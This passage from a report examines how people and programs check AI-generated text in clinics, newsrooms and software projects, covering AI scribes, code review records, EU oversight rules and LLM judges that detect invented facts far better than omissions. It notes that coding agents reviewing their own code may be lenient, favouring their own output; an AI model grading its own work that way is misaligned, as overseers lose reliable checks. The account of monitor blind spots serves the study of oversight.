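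The prevalence effect is well established for searching images, but someone reading a note follows its meaning and may notice a wrong dose without looking for one. If the effect carries over to text, it should be strongest for template systems, where errors are rare. If AP's count is right, an editor who read all its earnings stories would go for months without finding an error caused by the algorithm. For AI scribes, the planted errors in these experiments are not unrealistically common. An error appeared in 22% of the drafts that Biro's physicians read, while Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31% of notes from real AI scribes.

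### Where human review removed most errors

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

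| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review of drafts makes a real difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, who reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then roughly halved what was left, which was harder because the most obvious errors had already gone. Clinics that use AI scribes usually have no transcriptionist, so the doctor's review is the only one.

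Speech recognition errors are also easier to see than those of a language model, whose drafts read smoothly even when they are wrong. The speech recognition software wrote "cereal" for "serial", and turned an instruction to follow up in three to five days into "neck veins are evaluated". It made more than seven errors in every hundred words, so the transcriptionists could hardly have forgotten that the text needed checking.

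Some of the speech recognition errors left a normal-looking sentence. In one note, "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" became "adequate evaluation", which reverses the meaning of a statement about a possible tumour. In another, the doctor prescribed the opioid painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note read as an order for regular doses.

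### From simulations to daily work

Most of these experiments are too small to give precise rates. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be from about 43% to 82%. The participants also knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm a patient, which may have made them less careful than at work, although they probably had fewer interruptions and knew that someone would look at their answers.

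Doctors in real clinics seem to use AI drafts more cautiously than the physicians in Biro's simulation did. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), clinicians in live trials used few of the drafted replies and edited nearly all the ones they used. So the simulation may overstate how often doctors send a draft unedited, but perhaps not how often they miss an error, since several of its physicians edited a faulty draft without correcting the error.

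The strongest evidence from daily practice is a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Slightly fewer missed cancers surfaced before the next screening with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), though this difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI support can improve the overall result even if radiologists sometimes follow wrong suggestions, as long as those are rare enough, but it doesn't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

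Sánchez suggests that AI helped in screening but not in the trial with written cases because of the type of output. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, while a physician checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to do almost as much reasoning as without the suggestion. None of the trials tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results for anagrams and easy sums, where people caught most wrong answers because checking took seconds. It would also mean that reviewers are least likely to catch errors on open-ended tasks, where AI makes the most.

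A study in four Polish clinics looked at how months of AI use affect doctors, which an hour-long experiment can't show. Doctors who had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies also did some procedures without it. In those procedures, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The doctors may have lost some of their skill or got used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps. But the study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

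Some faults can also go unnoticed in daily work, however carefully people check individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could tell when a particular alert was wrong, but to count the missed cases, someone had to review the records of patients who never triggered an alert.

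## How newsrooms, clinics and software teams check AI output now

A hospital can use its records to count the sepsis cases its software missed, but it is harder to find out how carefully a doctor read a draft note or a programmer read a patch, because reading leaves little trace. Most of the evidence comes from asking people. They may overstate how careful they are, and they can report only the errors they noticed. Records of edits and approvals don't depend on memory, but someone can approve a text without reading it properly.

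### Norwegian newsrooms

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what it costs to have a person check AI output, and published the answers in November 2026. They came from the AI unit of Schibsted Media, which owns the country's largest newspaper, VG, and from editors at the regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, which Schibsted also owns, and the small local paper *Fjell-Ljom*. None of the three had measured how long checking takes. Schibsted and *Bergens Tidende* help fund the research centre Trattner directs, and he is preparing a funding application with *Fjell-Ljom*. He discloses these ties, but they give him a reason to present the newsrooms favourably.

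VG publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, a language model suggests a headline, search terms and other details, and a second model checks the suggestions. A journalist then checks whatever passes, and in some of the newsrooms that use the system, an editor does too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all these newsrooms. The second model may reject good suggestions and accept bad ones, so its rejection rate doesn't show how often the first model is wrong. To find out how often the second model makes each kind of mistake, Schibsted, VG's owner, would need people to grade a sample of rejected suggestions and a sample of accepted ones.

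*Bergens Tidende* publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day. It doesn't currently allow AI to write them, but a language model writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and an editor takes another minute or two. Writing it by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. If checking takes a reporter one minute on average and writing takes four, the newsroom saves 45 to 60 minutes of reporters' time a day. The editor's check would reduce the overall saving only if editors didn't check the short versions when reporters wrote them.

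Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or for leaving out what the reporter considers the main point. He told Trattner that hallucinations "almost never" occur and that the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way.

Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's AI unit, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". Trattner says Johansson and Vold can both be right, because Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general and Vold about summaries of a text the reporter has just finished. The narrow task may produce fewer errors, or the reporter may catch them more quickly, and Trattner says he can't separate the two explanations. If the task explains the low error rate, a newsroom copying *Bergens Tidende* could have anyone check the summaries, but if the reporter's knowledge explains it, handing the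 job to a separate checking desk would let more errors through.

Trattner's main conclusion is that checking is quick for whoever did the original work. He contrasts the newsroom with two surveys of office workers. In one, by the software company Workday, employees said that rework used up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them. In the other, employees said that each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. The people who check such documents often didn't do the work behind them. But the documents were also longer than a news summary, and their length alone could explain much of the extra time.

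### What doctors report and what they edit

A doctor checking an AI scribe's note is in a similar position to the reporter at *Bergens Tidende*, because the doctor was in the consultation. In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) for *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), and 141 of the GPs used a scribe. Of those 141, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About two thirds of them saw more than 25 patients a day. For a GP with 26 patients, that error rate would mean finding roughly three to eight faulty notes a day.

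Most users didn't seem troubled by this. Four in five said the scribe reduced their documentation time, and 55% rated its notes better than standard ones. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, while 14% rated them significant to critical. Only 9% were very or extremely concerned about the legal risks.

The survey also shows that a corrected note doesn't necessarily contain an error. GPs most commonly estimated that 10% to 30% of notes had errors, but 41% of users said they corrected nearly all their notes. A GP might reword a sentence or add a detail to a note with no mistakes. Blease and colleagues suggest that GPs treat the scribe's output as a draft and save time because editing is quicker than writing from scratch.

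The real share of faulty notes could be well above what GPs report. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages for planted errors missed about two thirds of the errors. If a GP missed the same proportion and found errors in 20% of notes, about 60% of the notes would contain an error, assuming no note had more than one. GPs may do better because they remember the consultation, but a survey can't show whether they do.

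The sample also limits the results. The GPs volunteered through an online network for doctors, early users may be keener on the technology than most, and 86% of the users had one product, Heidi Health. Their answers about where scribes struggle are still useful, because a GP is likely to notice when one type of consultation keeps needing more corrections. They mentioned consultations with several patients or carers in the room (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language isn't English (31%). A GP who reads the notes from these consultations more closely is adjusting trust to the task, as Lee and See recommend.

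Editing records show what doctors change in AI drafts, so researchers don't have to rely on doctors' memory. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. Eight researchers sorted 713 edits by subject, and an edit could fall under more than one.

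| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Switching between lay and medical terms | 7.2% |
| How certain a statement sounds | 4.1% |

Clinicians mostly changed the medical content, not the style. Some edits look like corrections, such as changing a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Others added details a specialist would want to know, such as the affected finger in a hand surgery note. A few made the draft less definite. One clinician replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative.

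Guo and colleagues had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so their percentages aren't error rates. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. A note that goes into the record unchanged may have been perfect, or the doctor may not have read it, and editing records don't show which. Editing records also don't show the errors that remain in an edited note.

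### Drafted replies to patients

Counting edits is especially difficult when several replies would be acceptable. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) addresses this problem for AI-drafted answers to patients' messages. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the researchers built a tool that compares AI replies with those by health professionals. They then analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors at a rural health system. The AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

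In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Leaving out that question would be a serious omission even if everything in the draft were true, and a doctor would notice it only by thinking about the patient's symptoms independently of the draft.

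Dartmouth reports that doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than they would spend writing a reply. The researchers estimated editing from differences in the text and haven't yet studied how long doctors take, so the study doesn't establish this. Two good replies can also differ a lot. When clinicians wrote replies for the comparison, the form had a space for any assumptions they had to make, and two doctors who assumed different things could reasonably have written different answers.

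Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says doctors he works with report that drafts save them roughly 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it, and that changing 75% of it may take more effort than starting again. Adapting the models to the way individual doctors write reduced the estimated editing by 26%. This should save time, but doctors might also read a draft less carefully if it sounds more like their own writing.

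### What programmers say about checking

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which ran on its question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how much people trust AI output in their work, and 14,304 people answered the question.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
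| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four answers and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% in 2025. Trust may well have risen, but the change in wording could explain much of the jump. Someone who trusts AI only when they can verify its output might have answered no to a plain question about trust.

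The most popular answer is a sensible rule, since people in experiments caught most errors when checking took seconds. Programmers' use of AI fits the rule fairly well. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. But the rule works only if people verify the output, and surveys differ widely on whether they do.

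Studies of AI coding cover different questions. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers surveyed in October 2025. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 116 people described their habits with AI-generated code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 scientists' accounts of how they check such code.

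| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kerner | Developers manually review most or all AI code before merging it | 82% |
| Sonar | They "completely agree" that they always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
| *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* | They thoroughly read every line before running it | 25% |
| *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* | They read the code as part of checking it | 19% |

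These figures are compatible, because a team might run code before anyone has read it and still review it before it joins the main program. The scientists most often checked code by running it to see whether it produced an error message (53%). This check would miss the faults most likely to damage a scientific result, because a wrong calculation usually runs without one. Another 23% looked at the output, which can reveal a wrong calculation if the scientist already has a good idea of the right answer, and only 3% mentioned a set of tests.

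Sonar says that only 48% of developers always check AI code, but another 27% somewhat agreed that they do. Sonar sells software that checks code, and LeadDev's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so both companies benefit if readers conclude that teams aren't checking enough.

Many developers say they don't fully understand the AI code they review. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said that reviewers grasp the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 69% of 202 developers agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The developers in that study most often compared the code with the requirements (63%) or looked through the changed lines (56%), while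 38% relied on automated tests.

The amount of code to check is growing. Developers told Sonar in 2025 that AI had written or substantially helped with 42% of the code they committed. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts the share at 65% and reports that 76% of developers can't verify AI code fast enough.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, all but one of the respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This shows that silent errors are a common experience, but it doesn't show how often they occur, because nobody counted the code that worked. Most programmers could also name a subtle bug they wrote themselves. Few organisations could supply a better figure, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users.

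### Review records in software projects

Public software projects record who commented on each proposed change and who approved it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares changes written by AI agents and by people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' changes had some recorded review.

| Who reviewed the change | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
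| AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

A person took part in about 42% of the reviews of agents' changes, which covered about 30% of all the agents' changes. Many of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent rather than assessments of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar result from Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' changes.

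This is far below the 82% in LeadDev's survey, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. LeadDev asked people about their workplaces, while these records come from public projects, where one person may run an agent and merge its work alone. That person might read every line without leaving a comment. The records therefore give a minimum for human checking, and the survey figure is probably closer to a maximum.

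Software projects seem to be getting more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that accept changes from AI agents, the share merging every such change without recorded review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. But AI systems may be doing more of the reviewing. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. These agents may be lenient reviewers if they prefer their own output to better human work, as models did in Epoch's tests.

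Projects also check some types of change more than others. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* interprets this as projects reviewing the changes they consider risky. Unreviewed tests can be risky even though users never run them, because a team may later rely on those tests to check the agent's code.

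### Rules that rely on a human check

Several laws and official guidelines depend on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a check or the share of errors a check should catch.

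Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk, its autonomy and the context of use. It classifies systems by what people use them for, not by the kind of output, though a deployer could reasonably read the proportionality rule as a reason to check free text more closely than a filled-in form. Template systems mostly fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This exclusion depends on the system, not the task, so a language model that writes earnings stories from clean fields gets no lighter treatment than one that summarises interviews.

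News summaries and coding assistants are generally not high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't cover them. Article 50 requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption gives newsrooms a reason to have a person review every such text, but Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

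The Texas attorney general used consumer-protection law against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general's office alleged was probably inaccurate. The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Hospitals took on no duties under the settlement, though the attorney general urged them to consider whether such products are appropriate and to train their staff.

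A hospital would find it hard to test this claim. By the calculation used for AP's stories, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident in it. They would also have to agree on what "severe" means, and the Fox audit shows how much an error count can depend on such a definition. The settlement doesn't separate structured from open-ended output, but an explanation of the figure would at least let a hospital see which task the company measured.

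NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, published in April 2025, puts more duties on the organisation deploying the scribe. As Blease and colleagues summarise it, the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer to identify risks, assess the effects on data protection, and integrate the scribe with its existing systems. It must also make sure the scribe meets the rules on data security and medical devices, train its staff, and keep monitoring the scribe's performance. In June 2025 NHS England told staff to stop using scribes that weren't registered as at least a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class.

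The guidance also comes closest to separating the two kinds of output. Under it, a tool that only transcribes speech into text the user can easily verify is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. This distinction follows how hard the output is to check, but it affects only what the supplier and the organisation must do before doctors start using the scribe. After that, Blease and colleagues note, the clinician is responsible for the accuracy of the record, whichever parts the software wrote.

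## Checks suited to each kind of task

Suppose a clinic's software produces 1,000 documents a month. Of these, 900 are appointment letters that a template system fills in from database fields, and 0.1% of the letters contain an error. The other 100 are consultation notes written by an AI scribe, and 30% of the notes contain an error.

| | Documents | Error rate | Documents with an error, on average |
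|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letters | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Consultation notes | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.1% | 30.9 |

About 97% of the errors are in the notes, which make up a tenth of the output, so the overall error rate of 3.1% is much too low for the notes and much too high for the other type of document.

A clinic that relied on the average error rate could easily check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper about measuring the time AI saves, gives an example in which looking up one figure takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line of a draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 minutes divided by 600) contain an error. A manager who knew only the 3.1% average would therefore decide against full checks. But if a full check catches every error, those 27 minutes prevent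 an average loss of 180 minutes on each consultation note and 36 seconds on each appointment letter.

If the clinic doesn't know these rates, it has to estimate them from a sample. A random sample of 50 documents would contain five notes on average and would have about a one in five chance of containing no errors. If one of five notes had an error, the true error rate for notes could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%.

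Sampling each type separately gives a much better estimate for the same work. If the clinic checks 40 notes and ten letters, it should find about 12 faulty notes, which would put the true error rate for notes between about 18% and 45%. To get an overall rate, the clinic has to weight each type's error rate by its share of the output. Without weighting, 12 errors in 50 documents would suggest a rate of 24%, when the real one is 3.1%. Ten letters are too few to estimate a 0.1% error rate, but a program can compare all 900 letters with the database.

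### What a clean sample shows

If each document has a probability *p* of containing an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a sample contains no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

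By this rule, finding no errors in 50 documents supports a claim that the error rate is under 6%. An auditor would need to find no errors in 300 AP stories to support a claim of under 1%, and none in 3,000 to support a claim of under 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of no side effects means little without knowing how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). The physicians who read AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the planted errors. If a reviewer with that detection rate finds nothing wrong in 300 documents, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

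The limit also applies only to the kind of document in the sample. The clinic could check 3,000 appointment letters without finding an error and still know nothing about its consultation notes, which go wrong for different reasons. Even within one task, a sample of earnings stories from a week when no company split its shares can't show how the software handles a split. A new version of a language model could also change the error rate, so a deployer would need a new sample after an update.

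### Programs that check structured output

Programs can check the data, the rules and the finished text on a structured task. The invented company Brightwater Tools shows how.

Input validation means testing the data before the software uses them. A program can easily confirm that no field is empty and that the figures are for the right quarter. It can also compare fields with each other. Brightwater earned $12 million, or $0.60 a share, so it must have about 20 million shares. If the feed mistakenly gives the profit as $120 million, dividing by $0.60 gives 200 million shares. A program with last quarter's share count on file can hold the story until someone looks at it. Comparing two dates would also have stopped Quakebot's story about an earthquake in 2025.

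Input validation can't catch data that are wrong but consistent, such as the 2015 alerts for Californian earthquakes that never happened. Catching these errors takes a second feed, which costs money and may delay publication.

To test the rules, a programmer runs the software on invented inputs for which the right output is known.

| Last year | This year | Correct statement | What the simple formula gives |
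|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million profit | $12 million profit | Profit rose 20% | Profit rose 20% |
| $10 million loss | $12 million profit | Made a profit after last year's loss | Profit rose −220% |
| Neither profit nor loss | $12 million profit | Made a profit after breaking even | Division by zero, so no story |

These tests take time to write, but the computer can repeat them in seconds whenever someone changes a rule. They work equally well on rules written by a language model. Their weakness is that somebody has to think of each case. When a new kind of error gets through, the programmer can add a test for it so that it doesn't come back.

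Rule tests give less assurance when a language model writes the sentences, because its errors are less predictable. The publisher can instead have a program compare the names and numbers in each finished story with the fields. This would catch "$21 million" in place of "$12 million" but miss an invented explanation such as "thanks to strong demand", which contains no name or number to compare.

An alarm holds back items with unusual values, such as the 90% fall in a share price that AP's later system reported to an editor. Suppose a publisher produces 3,000 stories a quarter, three of them wrong, and an alarm holds back 60, including two of the wrong ones. An editor then reads 60 stories instead of 3,000, and is less likely to stop paying attention because one in 30 is wrong instead of one in 1,000. The third wrong story gets through because its figures look normal. A more sensitive alarm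 might stop it but would also hold back more correct stories.

None of the publishers described earlier has reported how many errors these checks remove. The argument for them is that they take little effort to run and would have stopped several known failures.

### LLM judges and missing facts

A consultation note has no data fields to compare it with, so companies often have an LLM judge compare it with the transcript. Automated checks work fairly well on the statements a note contains, but omissions are much harder to detect. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

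*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which Fox and three others published in August 2026, measures the difference using 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy leaves out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. The researchers had to repair clinicians' notes before using them as the correct versions, because an automated audit found an important discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 notes it examined.

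Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which a judge gives the faulty note a lower score than the correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In real use, a judge has to decide whether to flag a single note, with no correct copy for comparison. Two designs gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a note was accurate and complete. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct ones. Designs that gave a score out of ten rarely flagged either kind of note. Changing the instructions, asking eight times instead of once, and searching automatically for a better prompt all failed to produce a usable detector.

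This is probably because an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. The judge can search the transcript for a drug that the note invented, but to catch a missing allergy, it first has to pick out the allergy in the transcript and then check whether the note includes it.

### Checking fact by fact

The researchers got better results by turning the search for omissions into a series of small questions:

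1. A language model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts. The average list has about 39.
2. Another model removes duplicates and anything the transcript doesn't support, then grades the remaining facts by importance.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. If any fact graded critical is missing, the system flags the note.

One item on the list might be that the patient is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The model then only has to check whether the note includes this allergy.

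The last step matters because here, too, an average makes an omission hard to detect. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, since one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes the total. On a subset of the pairs, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

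The researchers also tested a single prompt that tells a model to both list the facts and check them. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if it scored below ten out of ten in at least two runs.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with any omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes that it flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
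| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the doctor receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Both methods still miss most omissions. In their census of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues verified at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. If 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes had an omission, the separate steps would flag 37 of them, along with 23 correct notes. Of the 940 unflagged notes, 113 (12%) would still have an omission, compared with about 11% of those left unflagged by the single prompt. An unflagged note is therefore only slightly safer than one picked at random, and a doctor who skimmed the unflagged notes could miss more errors than if there were no automated check.

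Both methods did worst when a fact was missing from its main place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single prompt flagged four. Some doctors wouldn't call these omissions, but someone who looked only under "Allergies" could miss an allergy mentioned elsewhere.

A list of facts from the transcript also can't reveal statements the scribe invented, so a clinic that uses the separate steps needs another judge for these commission errors. The single prompt did well on them, with a paired score of 0.98.

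The flag rates also changed when the researchers tried both methods on 261 real notes from the census. The separate steps flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those in which the census had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the census's strict reviewers had dismissed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% of those with an omission, with 5.2% false alarms. A clinic would need to set its own threshold in the same way.

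The researchers sell evaluation tools and designed the separate-steps method themselves, but they have published the pairs of notes and the prompts so that others can test it.

### Marking doubtful sentences

An automated check can also point a clinician to particular sentences instead of passing or failing a whole note. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that marks sentences in a medical summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. They set its thresholds using labelled examples of the same kind of document, aiming to miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average.

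The system marked about nine in ten omissions across five collections of documents. It found far more than the fact-by-fact check because it marked much more text, including 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. In three collections of longer documents, it marked between 62% and 72% of the sentences, so a doctor checking a hospital record might have to reread about two thirds of it and would save little time.

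Three clinicians tested the system in 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of omissions without the system's marks and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The second figure rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the system marked but the clinician ignored. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the marks. An automated comparison of the edited summaries found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts in both cases. The system can point clinicians to more omissions, but the study doesn't show that it made the final summaries any better.

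The thresholds were less reliable when Bedi and colleagues applied them to another kind of document, so a hospital would have to label its own examples. GPT-5 supplied most of the study's labels, and it agreed with two clinicians about omissions somewhat less often than they agreed with each other.

### Letting the system decline

Letting a system stop without producing anything works well for structured tasks. A template system can stop when a field is empty or, like NTB's football software, when a match is unusual. A person then has to write the story, or the publisher has to do without it.

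Rejecting whole outputs discards much more usable text when the outputs are long summaries. Bedi and colleagues would have had to reject 28% to 84% of the summaries to limit invented statements as well as sentence marking did, and many of those rejected summaries contained no invented statements. Marking affected only 8% to 24% of the sentences and left the rest of each draft usable.

A scribe could also decline only part of the task, by leaving a single item blank. If the note with the invented aspirin allergy had said "allergies unclear" instead, the doctor would have known what to ask.

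The main objection is that a system can be confident and wrong. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, having a model answer twice, can't catch a mistake the model makes both times, and it costs about twice as much to run. Confidence scores need testing too. Bedi and colleagues tried existing detectors of unsupported text at their default setting. In five of seven tests, more than 15% of documents contained an invented sentence that the detector had not marked. Omissions are even harder to flag, because a model can't attach a warning to a fact it left out.

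### Planting known errors

A deployer can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting some and counting how many the reviewer reports. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no reviewer reported that it was missing.

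The GPT-5.5 reviews cost about $0.30 a paper, but writing errors subtle enough to test the models took more effort. Litvak's first attempts were too easy for the models to find. Planting errors also doesn't measure false alarms. The best reviewer made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were right.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, so a company could make its review process look good by planting obvious mistakes. A clinic would learn more by copying errors that audits have found in real notes, such as a halved dose or a physical examination recorded for a telephone appointment. It should include omissions too, since a reviewer can catch invented facts but still overlook missing ones.

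Planted errors can also show how much checking is enough. *Counting the Bandages* describes an AI reviewer that checked drafts with one wrong figure each. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. People may search differently, but a newsroom could use the same test to measure how many errors an editor misses by checking only a few figures.

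Testing doctors this way takes a lot of their time because a precise estimate requires many planted errors. Twenty give only a rough estimate, and even if a doctor catches 65 of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 74%. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so 100 notes would take seven and a half hours. The clinic would also have to make sure that no planted error stayed in a patient's record. But planting errors makes them more common, which might keep reviewers more alert.

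### Links from statements to sources

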